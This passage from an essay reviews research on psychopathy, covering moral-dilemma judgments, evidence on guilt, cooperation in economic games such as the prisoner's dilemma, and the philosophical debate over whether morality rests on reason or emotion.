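| | C | N | Kills the student to stop a deadly virus | Kills her to prevent cramps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary person** | 0.20 | 0.50 | 40% | 20% |
| **Cares less about norms** | 0.20 | 0.25 | 50% | 30% |
| **Cares more about consequences** | 0.33 | 0.50 | 50% | 17% |

The second and third people look equally utilitarian when the virus is deadly. But when it merely causes cramps, only the second is more willing than the ordinary person to kill the student.

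*Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment* applied this method to 443 people in a preregistered study. People with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to norms. Their sensitivity to consequences did not reliably differ, and they had no reliable preference for action or inaction. The weaker sensitivity to norms was mainly associated with manipulativeness and lack of feeling, the traits closest to Factor 1. According to Gawronski and Ng, other studies have also found weaker sensitivity to norms fairly consistently, while results on consequences are mixed.

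This is better evidence than the trolley studies give, and it makes psychopaths look much less like cool-headed utilitarians. But N measures how much a norm affects someone's answer, which depends on both whether he knows the norm and whether he gives it any weight. Participants also respond to the hospital stories by saying what they *would* do. We would expect a low N from someone who knows that killing the student is wrong and isn't much bothered by it.

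### When nobody meant any harm

Young and colleagues asked about right and wrong using stories in which a person's intention doesn't match the result. In one, Grace puts white powder from a container labelled "sugar" into her friend's coffee. The powder is poison, and the friend dies. In another version, the container is labelled "toxic" and Grace means to poison her friend, but the powder is sugar. Twenty psychopaths and 25 non-psychopaths from a Wisconsin prison rated acts like these from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (acceptable).

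| | Psychopaths | Non-psychopaths |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended harm** | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| **Failed attempt to harm** | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| **Accidental harm** | 4.63 | 3.84 |
| **Harmless act** | 6.17 | 6.02 |

The two groups agreed almost exactly about everything except accidents, which the psychopaths judged more leniently, a difference of borderline significance. Fifteen of the 20 psychopaths were more lenient than the average non-psychopath, and the difference appeared in 37 of the 48 stories, so it did not depend on a few unusual men or stories. But across all 64 inmates tested, including those with middling scores, the correlation between psychopathy and leniency was only 0.22, which also fell short of significance.

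Young and colleagues suggest that a death normally makes people judge an act harshly even when nobody meant any harm, and that psychopaths judge such accidents less harshly because the victim's suffering affects them less. They also suggest that psychopaths may focus on the stated intention and neglect the result. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The psychopaths were not obviously wrong to forgive Grace, who had every reason to think the powder was sugar. Darin Strauss, who felt guilty for decades after a cyclist swerved in front of his car, might have been better off with a little of their leniency. Young and colleagues accept that the psychopaths' answer was in a sense the more rational one. But the psychopaths may have forgiven Grace because they cared less that her friend was dead.

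Standard dilemmas may also leave out the wrongs that psychopaths are worst at judging. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, argue that a person can solve an abstract trolley problem by reasoning alone, whereas seeing what is wrong with frightening someone may require some response to fear. They separated judgments about physical harm from those about emotional distress in samples of ordinary people, and found that psychopathic traits did affect the judgments about distress. People who scored high on these traits also reported threatening and bullying others more, so their views may partly be excuses for what they had already done.

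### How large are the differences?

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated 0.16 with atypical moral decision-making, defined as giving utilitarian answers to sacrificial dilemmas, and 0.10 with less advanced moral reasoning.

The studies of reasoning used tests based on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. A typical problem concerns Heinz, whose wife will die unless he steals a drug. Either decision can earn a high score, because the score depends on the reason given. Someone who thinks about whether Heinz will go to prison scores lower than someone who thinks about the value of a life or the importance of law.

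These are very small correlations. Suppose half of a group is high in psychopathy and half gives atypical answers. With the correlation of 0.16 for decision-making, 58 per cent of the high scorers would give atypical answers, compared with 42 per cent of the others. With the correlation of 0.10 for reasoning, the figures would be 55 and 45 per cent. Psychopathy would account for about 2.6 per cent of the variation in decision-making and 1 per cent in reasoning. Trying to identify psychopaths from their answers would be little more accurate than guessing at random.

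Even these figures may be too high. Marshall and colleagues describe both correlations as significant in their summary, but in their results they report a p-value of 0.11 for the one with reasoning, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold. The average correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, a difference that just missed significance. Journals may have been more likely to publish studies that found a correlation.

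The larger correlation also depends on counting utilitarian answers as a sign of abnormal judgment. A utilitarian would say the psychopaths got those dilemmas right more often than other people.

However, an average can hide real differences. Correlations in individual samples ranged from −0.41 to 0.67. Only about a tenth of the participants came from prisons or psychiatric settings, though Marshall and colleagues found no reliable difference between kinds of sample. Different psychopathic traits might also affect people's answers in opposite ways, so that the effects cancel out in the total score. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that the four groups of traits in the PCL-R had contrasting links with answers to sacrificial dilemmas. Marshall and colleagues found little sign of this across studies, but they had too few to test for it properly.

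The link was clearer in a separate analysis of six studies that asked people how much various concerns matter when they decide whether something is wrong. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (−0.26) and to fairness (−0.17). A person who says that somebody's suffering has little to do with whether an act is wrong may not understand something about morality. Or he may know that other people think suffering matters, and be reporting that it doesn't matter much to him.

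Taken together, the studies make it hard to believe that psychopaths can't tell right from wrong. Psychopaths condemn murder and attempted murder as firmly as other prisoners do, and can apparently sort moral offences from conventional ones when they have to. They do show a modest tendency to give less weight to norms and to victims. A questionnaire can't rule out that they have merely learned the right answers, but most people also learned from somebody else that stealing is wrong.

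### Do high scorers really lack guilt?

These findings bear on guilt only if the people in the studies lacked it, and the evidence for that is indirect. Most of it is the checklist item, which a rater scores from an interview and a file. A prisoner who insists he is innocent will show no remorse for the crime, and a good liar can fake remorse. The rater also knows what the prisoner has done, which may make it hard to believe he is sorry.

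Cima and colleagues also put their participants through a standard stress procedure and measured their cortisol, a hormone that normally rises under stress. It rose significantly in the non-psychopathic offenders and in the men without convictions, but not in the psychopaths. This suggests that the psychopaths reacted weakly to stress. But a person can stay calm under pressure and still feel bad about having hurt somebody, so the test provides little evidence about guilt in particular.

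The more anxious psychopaths in Koenigs and colleagues' study don't fit the picture of an unfeeling person. They averaged 21.2 on an anxiety scale, compared with 12.7 for the non-psychopaths, but their average PCL-R score was 31.2, close to the calm psychopaths' 32.1. Many researchers distinguish primary psychopaths, whose emotions are thought to be weak from the start, from secondary psychopaths, whose behaviour may come from too much emotion. A secondary psychopath could feel guilty often and still act badly.

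The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen goes further and doubts that the diagnosis identifies a real condition. In his book *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), he argues that decades of research have not supported the main claims about psychopaths, including the claim that they have no conscience. He also argues that courts and prisons should stop relying on the diagnosis. The same year, Larsen and colleagues reviewed studies of empathy in people assessed with Hare's checklists and concluded that the evidence does not support the common belief that psychopaths lack it.

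Some of the research on moral judgment supports his doubts. If psychopathy were a single condition centred on a distinctive lack of feeling, we might expect clearer results than scattered small correlations. Young and colleagues also tested only white inmates, because earlier studies had found deficits in thinking and feeling in white psychopaths but not in African-American inmates with high scores. This casts some doubt on whether the checklist measures the same thing in everyone, as it is supposed to.

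Researchers who defend the construct of psychopathy can answer that many of the studies with disappointing results had little chance of finding an effect. Koenigs and colleagues make this argument about Cima's study, which used a low cut-off for psychopathy, and about a study of ordinary people, few of whom would have been psychopaths by the usual standard. Any review that counts how many studies found no significant difference has the same problem, because a dozen small studies can each miss a real effect. Combining their data is a fairer test. *Rational, emotional, or both?* defends the construct differently, arguing that psychopathy can be one coherent syndrome even though its parts have different effects.

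Defenders also point out that PCL-R scores are reliable and are linked to antisocial behaviour. That link is to be expected, because the checklist gives points for past antisocial behaviour, and men who have committed many crimes tend to commit more. A list of previous convictions would predict some of the same behaviour without measuring conscience.

Larsen's critics seem to be right that a lack of significant differences doesn't prove that psychopaths feel as other people do. But he doesn't have to prove that to cast doubt on using psychopaths as examples of people without guilt. A PCL-R score of 30 shows that a man has behaved badly in many ways and that a rater thought him manipulative or cold, but not that he never feels guilty. Some of the men who gave normal answers about right and wrong may have felt guilty about what they had done.

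## How do psychopaths behave when cooperation pays?

Economic games are a better guide than questionnaires to whether someone will cheat, because players have to choose between their own gain and somebody else's, sometimes for real money. The games also help test whether strategic reasoning can substitute for guilt. If it can, people who feel little guilt should cooperate when repetition, reputation or the threat of retaliation makes cooperation profitable, and cheat when nothing does.

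This prediction is more specific than the claim that such people are selfish. Suppose someone has £10 to share with a stranger. In the dictator game, the stranger has to accept whatever he is given. In the ultimatum game, he can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. *Investigating social-contextual determinants of cooperation in incarcerated violent offenders* (Scheeff, Jusyte and Schönenberg, 2018) reports that people typically give about 30 per cent in the dictator game and offer about 40 per cent in the ultimatum game. The table compares these shares with those of three imaginary people.

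| | Stranger must accept | Stranger can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical person** | £3 | £4 |
| **Strategist without guilt** | £0 | £4 |
| **Slightly less generous person** | £2 | £3 |
| **Fixed cheat** | £0 | £0 |

The strategist changes his behaviour far more than the typical person, and is just as generous as that person when the stranger can refuse. The psychologist Linda Mealey expected primary psychopaths to be more like the fixed cheat. *Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games* explains that she thought they might follow a fixed antisocial strategy, which would lose them money in the long run as people stopped dealing with them.

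Most of the players in this research were students or prisoners who rated themselves on questionnaires, and few had a diagnosis of psychopathy. Even those with a diagnosis may have felt some guilt. The games therefore test the prediction on people who probably feel less guilt than average, not on people who feel none.

### When nothing stops people from cheating

Balafoutas, García-Gallego and colleagues (*Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates*, 2021) had male inmates in two Greek prisons play one-shot games for money paid into their prison accounts. In one game, an inmate whose partner had trusted him could split €40 equally or keep €35. About two-thirds split it. Those who kept the €35 averaged 41 on a scale of selfishness and callousness from 16 to 64, compared with 33 for those who split the money. Inmates who defected in a prisoner's dilemma also had higher psychopathy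 scores than those who cooperated.

This follows from the prediction, since the partner could not retaliate. However, the inmates filled in the questionnaire after the games, so those who had just kept €35 may have been more willing to agree that they look after themselves first.

In *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, Kuper-Smith, Voulgaris and colleagues (2024) measured psychopathy with the PCL-R instead of a questionnaire. They found no significant link between psychopathy and behaviour among 35 men in a Hamburg prison. Among the 24 who had time to play four one-shot games, including the prisoner's dilemma, psychopathy had almost no correlation with cooperation (−0.005).

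That pilot study could easily have missed a real effect. Only one man scored 30 or more, and even with all 35 men, only a correlation of about 0.4 or higher would have shown up reliably. The money was imaginary, and the experimenter sat at the table while the men chose. In one of the four games, cooperating was the most profitable choice whatever the other player did, yet a quarter of the men didn't cooperate, so some of them were probably not paying much attention to the payoffs.

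*The strategy of psychopathy* (Gervais, Kline and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known study of students. The students talked with two strangers for ten minutes and then played an unannounced prisoner's dilemma once with each of them. Each player had $3 to keep or give away, and the experimenters doubled any money given. If both players gave, each ended up with $6, and if both kept, each had $3. A player who kept his money and received the other's had $9. These are the same payoffs as in the postal swap, with each point worth $3.

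Students who scored high on callousness and manipulativeness were more likely to keep the money if the other person had often interrupted them, and also if the conversation had revealed no common ground, such as a shared friend or hobby. Gervais and colleagues conclude that these students defected on people who were unlikely to be much use to them later. This fits the prediction quite well, since a shared friend makes another meeting more likely.

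But the game was designed to rule out punishment and damage to a player's reputation, so a careful strategist would have kept the $3 every time. The students may instead have had a habit of treating potentially useful people well, or they may have been nicer to people they liked. Someone annoyed at being interrupted can hold back $3 without thinking about the future.

Ellwood (2021), in *Subclinical psychopathy is associated with strategic social behavior*, also reports that other players were no more likely to defect on high scorers or to expect them to defect. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, by members of the same team, found that observers generally couldn't tell who was going to defect. Ten minutes of conversation apparently wasn't enough to reveal defectors, which is a problem for Gauthier, whose constrained maximisers benefit only if they can recognise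 one another.

Psychopathy questionnaires may also measure a broader readiness to pursue one's own gain at other people's expense. Psychopathy shares this readiness with narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism, and people who score high on it tend to score high on the other three. People with more psychopathic traits cooperate less in imaginary one-shot games, but the link disappears among people with the same level of this broader readiness. Lack of guilt could be part of that readiness, but the games can't separate it from ordinary greed.

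### Paying to punish somebody else

A strategist should leave punishing cheats to others unless he expects to benefit from it. *Psychopathic individuals recognize unfairness but are less likely to punish it* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which Zhuo Yang and colleagues let 93 students punish players who had divided money unfairly. Students with high psychopathy scores punished less often and less severely than the others when they had to spend their own money on it, but just as often and as severely when punishing was free.

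High scorers didn't seem any worse at recognising unfairness, so the difference was probably in what they were willing to give up. But when the same researchers surveyed more than 13,800 adults in China, high scorers said they would be less willing to punish even when punishing carried no risk. The survey asked about imaginary cases, so the experiment is better evidence of what people do, although its sample was small and mostly female.

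If high scorers behave this way outside the laboratory, a group of them would have trouble getting anyone to confront a forager who hoards meat.

### When the other person can retaliate

*Social economic decision-making and psychopathy* (Gunschera, Brazil and Driessen, 2022) reports a series of meta-analyses of results from many economic games. People with higher levels of psychopathy cooperated less. They took other players' ability to retaliate into account about as much as everyone else did. Whether they earned more or less depended on the game.

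The result on retaliation is evidence against the idea that high scorers cheat whatever the consequences, but it doesn't show that they are strategists. In the sharing example, the strategist gives £4 more when the stranger can refuse, while the typical person gives only £1 more. If high scorers start out less generous and respond to the threat only as much as other people do, they are like the slightly less generous person, who gives £2 when the stranger can't refuse and £3 when the stranger can.

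Some individual studies show the same thing. In *Selective Fair Behavior as a Function of Psychopathic Traits*, people who scored high on primary psychopathy offered strangers less in both the dictator and the ultimatum game. *Mediating role of attenuated physiological arousal* reports that such people chose unfair divisions more often whether or not the other person could take revenge. The prisoners in Hamburg raised their average offer from 41 to 50 per cent when the other person could refuse it, and the size of the increase was almost uncorrelated with psychopathy (−0.06).

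By contrast, Scheeff and colleagues describe earlier research in which people with psychopathic traits gave less than others in the dictator game but offered as much in the ultimatum game, as a strategist would. But small studies can easily miss a modest difference in ultimatum offers, so the pooled result deserves more weight.

### When the same people meet again

Scheeff and colleagues tested whether expecting to meet a partner again changed men's behaviour. They compared 52 men in German prisons for violent crimes with 46 men without convictions. Each man repeatedly divided 10 units between himself and a partner, and every unit he gave away was worth two to the partner. He met some partners once and others twice. At a second meeting, the partner (really a computer program) gave back as many units as the man had given at the first.

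For each unit he gave at the first of two meetings, a man therefore lost one unit and later gained two. A strategist who knew this would give nothing to someone he met only once, all 10 units at the first of two meetings, and nothing at the second. Across both groups, the men gave an average of 4.0, 5.4 and 3.6 units in these three situations. The offenders gave less overall than the other men, but repetition changed how much they gave by about as much.

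Among the offenders, psychopathy had a correlation of −0.26 with giving to partners they met once and −0.05 with giving to partners they met twice. This fits the idea that psychopathic men are generous only when it benefits them, but with 52 men the difference could easily be due to chance. The correlations were also not significant after a correction for the number tested. Callousness, which is closer to a lack of guilt than the other traits measured, had a correlation of only −0.06 with giving in single meetings, much weaker than the correlations for criminal tendencies and an erratic lifestyle.

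None of these offenders took part because of a diagnosis of psychopathy. *Diminished cooperativeness of psychopaths in a prisoner's dilemma game yields higher rewards* (Mokros, Menner and colleagues, 2008) does cover criminal psychopaths, who were patients in high-security hospitals. *A Comparison of Professional Traders and Psychopaths* (Noll, Endrass and colleagues, 2012) describes the game used in that study and reprints many of the results.

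The players imagined a water shortage lasting 40 days. Each day a player could collect his own ration or steal his neighbour's as well. He got 5 litres if neither stole, 8 if only he stole, 1 if both stole and none if only the neighbour stole. A computer played the neighbour. It stole only after the player had stolen twice in a row, and stopped as soon as he did.

A player who never stole got 200 litres. A player could get the most, 263 litres, by stealing on 21 of the 40 days (every other day and both of the last two), because the neighbour never retaliated against an isolated theft.

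Ten of the 24 psychopaths stole at least once, compared with two of the 24 men from the general population. These counts give the odds ratio of 7.86 that Mokros and colleagues report, (10/14)/(2/22). The psychopaths averaged 205 litres and the other men 200. The psychopaths' neighbours averaged 181 litres, but would have had 200 if nobody had stolen. The thefts therefore took about 19 litres from the neighbour for every 5 the psychopaths gained.

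Those who stole also gained less than they could have. The fourteen who never stole got exactly 200 litres each, so the ten who did must have averaged about 212, from ten or eleven thefts each. The same number of thefts on non-consecutive days would have brought them more than 230 litres, so some must have stolen on consecutive days and provoked the neighbour.

Noll and colleagues gave the same game to 28 professional traders, and 22 of them stole. They stole about twelve times on average and ended up with 202 litres. Their overall psychopathy scores were close to those of the general population and well below the patients'. A person therefore doesn't have to be a psychopath to play like this. But the traders had heard about the earlier results, which may have turned the game into a contest.

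Other studies of repeated games have produced conflicting results. Noll and colleagues mention a 1976 study by Cathy Widom in which psychopaths cooperated as much as the comparison group. In *Neural Correlates of Social Cooperation and Non-Cooperation as a Function of Psychopathy* (2007), Rilling, Glenn and colleagues had 30 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in a brain scanner. Those who scored high on psychopathy, especially the men, defected more often and were less likely to keep cooperating once both players had started to, although a strategist would normally want to preserve mutual cooperation. *How group composition affects cooperation in fixed networks* found that over 50 rounds, groups in which half the members scored high on psychopathy cooperated less than groups of low scorers.

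In *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Testori, Harris and colleagues, 2019), 192 people played 30 rounds against a forgiving computer. The only psychopathic trait consistently linked to less cooperation was fearless dominance, roughly boldness with other people, and its effect was very small. Coldheartedness, which sounds more like a lack of guilt, had no clear effect.

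*Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* (Balbuena, Kolla and Logan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 male students, who had scored in the top or bottom quarter on a psychopathy questionnaire, played 40 rounds of a game in pairs for a cent a point. Two students who always cooperated would have earned 100 points each. High scorers averaged 73 points and low scorers 74. High scorers cheated without provocation about as often as low scorers did (42 per cent of the time compared with 45), but they retaliated more often after a partner cheated (78 per cent compared with 68). They also earned less when they played each other.

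Their readiness to retaliate is compatible with Yang's finding that high scorers avoid paying to punish, because people punish a cheat in a prisoner's dilemma by defecting, which also earns the punisher more in that round.

Balbuena and colleagues also simulated what players with the students' habits would earn against tit-for-tat. A steady cooperator would get 100 points, a typical low scorer 82 and a typical high scorer 78. So neither group played the repeated game well, though they may not have tried hard with less than 30 cents at stake.

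*Situational Affordances and Psychopathy*, a Brock University dissertation, provides the most direct comparison of short and long relationships. Its meta-analysis found that psychopathy was related to exploiting other players, and that the strength of this link differed between one-shot and repeated games. In a separate experiment, the same people played prisoner's dilemmas of different lengths. The link between psychopathy and exploitation did not change with the length of the game, although a strategic player should exploit partners less in longer games. Length did affect how well people high in psychopathy performed, which fits the view that psychopathic traits are useful in brief encounters and harmful in lasting relationships.

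The prediction is therefore about half right. High scorers tend to cheat more when nothing stops them, but they don't reliably become as cooperative as other people when cooperation would benefit them. These results don't rule out strategic reasoning as a replacement for guilt, because many of these players reasoned poorly or acted on impulse. A better strategist would have kept cooperating with Rilling's partners once both had started to, but would also have stolen his neighbour's water every other day.

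## What does psychopathy show about reason and feeling in morality?

Some players with high psychopathy scores cheated in these games in ways that left them worse off. Their mistakes matter to philosophers because a well-known argument about morality assumes that psychopaths reason as well as anyone else.

The argument belongs to an old dispute. Sentimentalists, who usually follow David Hume, hold that moral judgment depends essentially on emotion. Rationalists, who usually follow Immanuel Kant, hold that it depends essentially on reason. If the rationalists are right, someone who reasons well but feels little should still be capable of morality. Psychopaths look like people of this kind, and they don't look moral. In outline:

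1. Psychopaths reason normally.
2. They lack moral emotions, such as guilt and concern for others.
3. They lack a moral sense.
4. So reasoning normally is not enough for a moral sense.

The conclusion follows from the first and third claims alone. The claim about emotion suggests what psychopaths need besides reason, but it supports sentimentalism only if no other deficit would explain their behaviour equally well.

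### Two versions of the argument

Shaun Nichols, in his 2004 book *Sentimental Rules*, holds that moral judgment combines rules with an emotional response to other people's suffering. This response makes a rule against hitting people seem more serious than a rule against wearing pyjamas to school. Reichlin explains that Nichols uses the example of psychopaths to argue against both a conceptual and an empirical form of rationalism.

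In the conceptual form of the view, it is part of the idea of moral judgment that a rational person who judges an act wrong has some motive to avoid it. Nichols asked people about a criminal who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Most said he really did understand that it was wrong, so the ordinary idea of moral judgment doesn't seem to include such a motive.

Empirical rationalists think people's capacity for moral judgment comes from their capacity to reason. Nichols argues against this using James Blair's finding that psychopaths didn't separate moral offences from conventional ones. A rationalist might blame this on a failure to take other people's perspectives. Nichols replies that autistic children often struggle to do this but still draw the distinction. He adds, according to a review of *Sentimental Rules* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that children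 make basic moral judgments long before they can simulate other people's minds.

Nichols also imagines rational Martians whose emotions differ from ours. According to a discussion published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, they would probably have different moral norms. We might be appalled by them, but on Nichols's view they would not be making an intellectual mistake.

Jesse Prinz makes a stronger claim. According to Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, Prinz holds that believing murder is wrong is the same thing as having a lasting disposition to feel disapproval of it. Prinz imagines a woman who grows up alone without moral feelings and then reads the great moral philosophers. She can work out which acts cause harm or violate a duty, but Prinz thinks she doesn't yet believe that any of them is wrong.

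Prinz thinks psychopaths are in much the same position. On his account, parents teach children right from wrong partly by punishing them and partly by withdrawing affection. A child who feels little fear learns little from punishment, and a child who feels little sadness isn't much troubled when a parent turns cold. He also thinks guilt is partly made of sadness, so such a child would grow up feeling little guilt.

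### Do psychopaths reason normally?

Robert Hare, who developed the PCL-R, describes a psychopath who was on his way to a party when he decided to buy some beer and realised he had left his wallet at home. He didn't want to walk back, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed the nearest petrol station, badly injuring the attendant. The robbery was cruel, and it also showed terrible judgment about how to avoid a walk.

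Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that psychopaths' practical reason is impaired, and that rationalists can therefore explain their immorality as well as sentimentalists can. She attributes the impairment largely to problems with attention. A man fixed on getting beer may lose sight of everything else, including the prison sentence he risks and the injury he does to the attendant. Laboratory studies give this some support. Psychopaths tend to overlook information that isn't central to what they are doing, and they are slow to abandon a previously rewarded response when it starts to bring losses.

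Jeanette Kennett goes further and doubts that psychopaths properly understand what it is to have an end. Someone whose end is to keep his job has a reason to get up for work tomorrow, whether or not he feels like it. If a psychopath can't see his own future interests as giving him reasons, it's not surprising that he can't see other people's interests that way either. In *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?* (Kennett, 2006), she concludes that rationalist accounts of moral judgment are perfectly compatible with the evidence that sentimentalists cite.

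The best evidence about planning comes from tests of executive functions, the abilities people use to hold a goal in mind, plan steps towards it, switch tasks and resist impulses. *Executive functions in psychopathy* (2024) combined 50 studies with 5,694 participants from 12 countries. Overall, psychopathy was associated with small deficits in inhibition and planning. These deficits were specific to the lifestyle and antisocial traits, and people with more of the interpersonal and emotional traits did better than others on some measures.

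This is a problem for explaining callousness by bad planning, because the coldest people should then plan worst. However, the pattern isn't entirely consistent. In a sample of 214 violent offenders, *Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions in Incarcerated Violent Offenders* linked lifestyle traits to starting a planning puzzle with too little thought, as expected, but also linked emotional traits to a less efficient strategy in a memory task.

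The tests also cover only part of what Kennett means by reason. The experimenter sets the goal, and the participant has to reach it. Someone could do this well without ever asking whether his own goals are worth pursuing, or whether other people's goals give him a reason to act.

But a rationalist who falls back on this wider idea of reason faces another problem. Zavaliy (2012), in *On Rational Amoralists*, argues that calling psychopaths irrational is either empirically false or conceptually problematic. A swindler who gets rich and stays out of prison is choosing effective means to his ends. If he counts as irrational just because he ignores his victims' interests, then "immoral people are irrational" is true by definition. Kennett can fairly reply that the man with the piece of wood neglects his own future, which is a failure of reason that has nothing to do with morality, but this reply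 doesn't apply to the swindler.

### Regret that changes nothing

An experiment by Arielle Baskin-Sommers and colleagues (2016) complicates the argument further, because psychopathic people felt regret but didn't use it to guide their choices. The players chose between two gambles and then saw how both turned out. Someone who loses 50 points and sees that the other gamble would have won 200 usually regrets the choice. Most people come to anticipate such regret and make choices to avoid it.

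People high in psychopathy did not report less regret than others, but the prospect of regret did not influence their choices, according to *Counterfactual thinking in psychiatric and neurological diseases*. *Rational, emotional, or both?* describes a similar pattern with fear, in which psychopathic people respond to a threat when they are attending to it but don't seem to use that emotional information in their decisions.

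The gambling result counts against two simple pictures of the psychopath, as a cool calculator and as someone who feels nothing, though regret over lost points is not guilt and the task harmed nobody. It also suggests that guilt might not restrain such a person. If guilt worked as regret did here, he might feel awful after every theft and go on stealing. Patricia Greenspan's view that guilt keeps people to their duties depends on people anticipating the guilt.

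### Do psychopaths lack moral emotions?

Psychopaths' bodies react normally to pictures of snakes and pointed guns in some experiments, so they can feel fear. Their empathy seems to depend on the task. Harma Meffert and colleagues found that when psychopaths were told to empathize with a person whose hand was being slapped, brain areas linked to empathy responded normally. In another study, psychopaths looking at a painful accident showed close to normal brain activity when they imagined it happening to themselves, but abnormally little when they imagined it happening to someone else.

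Brain activity is only indirect evidence of feeling, but these results suggest that psychopaths can empathise and mostly don't. Maibom compares them with people who adore their dogs and eat factory-farmed pork, or with slave owners who were tender to their own children. If psychopaths could care about their victims but have got used to not doing so, they tell us little about a being that is incapable of caring.

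In *Psychopathy as moral blindness* (2020), Larsen tries to save the emotional theory of psychopathy by making it less extreme. He argues that researchers have tested the idea that psychopaths have no emotions and can't make moral judgments at all, when they should have expected weaker emotions and slightly unusual judgments. Eyesight also comes in degrees, he notes, and it's hard to say exactly where poor sight becomes blindness.

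This fits the small correlations in the research on moral judgment much better than Hervey Cleckley's description of patients to whom good and evil had no meaning does. But it weakens the argument against rationalism, because a slight difference in judgment could come from slightly weak attention or planning as well as from slightly weak emotions.

### Does judgment without motivation count?

When researchers ask them, psychopaths condemn murder as firmly as other prisoners do. So if having a moral sense just means telling right from wrong, psychopaths seem to have one. Prinz would say that they are only repeating what other people call wrong. But he can't treat their lack of feeling as proof of this, because that would assume that moral judgment requires feeling, which the rationalists deny.

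Blair's study does not give Prinz independent proof either. As Levy notes, the psychopaths in the study treated too many rules as independent of authority. This is the opposite of the mistake Prinz takes the study to show, which is using "wrong" to mean something like "forbidden by the local authorities".

David Shoemaker argues that psychopaths are not criminally responsible because their lack of emotion makes them insensitive to moral reasons. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, found a similar problem in this argument. "Insensitive" might mean that a psychopath can't recognise that someone's pain is a reason not to hit that person, or that he recognises the reason but gives it no weight. According to Finlay, the argument either switches between these meanings or conflicts with the evidence.

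Sentimentalists face the same choice. They can claim that psychopaths can't tell right from wrong, but the evidence is mostly against this. There is better evidence that psychopaths aren't moved by the difference. That would show only that reason isn't enough to *motivate* people, which a rationalist about judgment can accept. It would still be a problem for rationalists who think that seeing what is right must move any rational person. They will answer that psychopaths are not fully rational, which leads back to the dispute about the robber and the swindler.

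Nichols argues against the conceptual form of rationalism by appealing to people's willingness to say that an uncaring criminal understands that hurting others is wrong. His case against the empirical form is that psychopaths' moral judgments are defective. These arguments seem to conflict, but he can hold both because the first concerns what people's concept of moral judgment allows and the second concerns real psychopaths. Still, the better psychopaths do on tests of moral judgment, the less support he has for the second argument.

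In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong suggests a middle position, that psychopaths fail to appreciate that what they do is wrong. Similarly, a smoker can know the lung cancer statistics but not appreciate the risk until a friend falls ill. Sinnott-Armstrong's description seems to fit many of the men in the studies, but "fail to appreciate" may mean a failure of thought, of feeling or of both.

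Whether or not a psychopath makes a moral judgment when he calls murder wrong, telling right from wrong is only one of the four capacities in a moral sense. To have a moral sense, he would also have to be moved by the difference, take responsibility for his wrongs and care about others for their own sake.

### Kennett's comparison with autistic people

Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, argued that a lack of empathy can't be what makes psychopaths amoral, though most people would guess that empathy is what they lack, if they lack anything besides reason. Researchers also describe autistic people as lacking empathy, yet many are thoroughly conscientious. Kennett thinks the difference is that autistic people have a reverence for reason. Roughly, they want to act on considerations that would justify what they do to anyone. *Psychopathy, Mindreading, and Moral Responsibility*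 (2010) quotes Kennett's description of autistic people as "conscientious, though often clumsy, moral agents".

Kennett and Nichols both appeal to evidence about autistic people but draw different conclusions. Nichols argues that autistic children show that moral judgment doesn't require skill at taking perspectives, which he takes to favour emotion. Kennett takes the case of autistic adults to favour reason, because she thinks it shows that morality doesn't require empathy.

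Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, objects that "empathy" means two things in Kennett's argument. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels, and affective empathy is responding to it with an appropriate feeling. Bollard argues that autistic people have difficulty with the cognitive kind but largely keep the affective kind, while psychopaths read other people well but aren't moved.

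In one study that Bollard describes, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than others to notice, but when they did, they reacted and offered comfort as often as the other children. In another study, autistic people were worse at identifying feelings from photographs, but once the experimenters told them the answers, they reacted as strongly as anyone else. Bollard also mentions Jerry, a fourteen-year-old who walked ten miles back to the hotel during a family holiday without realizing that his family would worry. They spent the day searching for him.

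*Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) also questions the description. Non-autistic people often fail to understand what autistic people feel, so philosophers who see the failure as one-sided may be mistaking a mutual difficulty for a defect in autistic people.

These objections greatly weaken Kennett's comparison because the two groups don't share the deficit it assumes they have in common. Part of Kennett's idea survives, though. *Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience* suggests that applying moral rules consistently can help autistic people avoid being corrupted by those around them. Jim Sinclair, an autistic writer whom Kennett discusses, once saw that it would be good to comfort a grieving person and wanted to do so, but had great trouble working out how. Kennett can interpret this as a sense of duty, while Bollard can interpret it as clear evidence that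 Sinclair cared.

Even if Kennett's comparison worked perfectly, it would give an example of morality without much empathy, not without guilt. Kennett doesn't claim that autistic people lack guilt, and we would expect a conscientious person who has accidentally hurt somebody to feel guilty.

### Joshua May's defence of reason

The philosopher Joshua May argues that moral judgment is mainly a matter of inference, much of it fast and unconscious. Emotions often accompany the judgment, but they either result from the reasoning or help to start it and keep it going. For example, someone who reads that a minister bought a villa feels angry only after working out that a contractor paid for it. May thinks psychopathy does not undermine this account, because psychopaths have problems with attention and learning as well as with feeling, and their moral judgments are not very unusual.

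Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, supports part of this. He finds no compelling evidence that emotion is necessary or sufficient for moral judgment, and adds that even if it were both, it wouldn't follow that moral judgments consist of emotions. Similarly, a good thermometer reads 20 degrees exactly when the room is at 20 degrees, but the reading and the room's temperature are different things.

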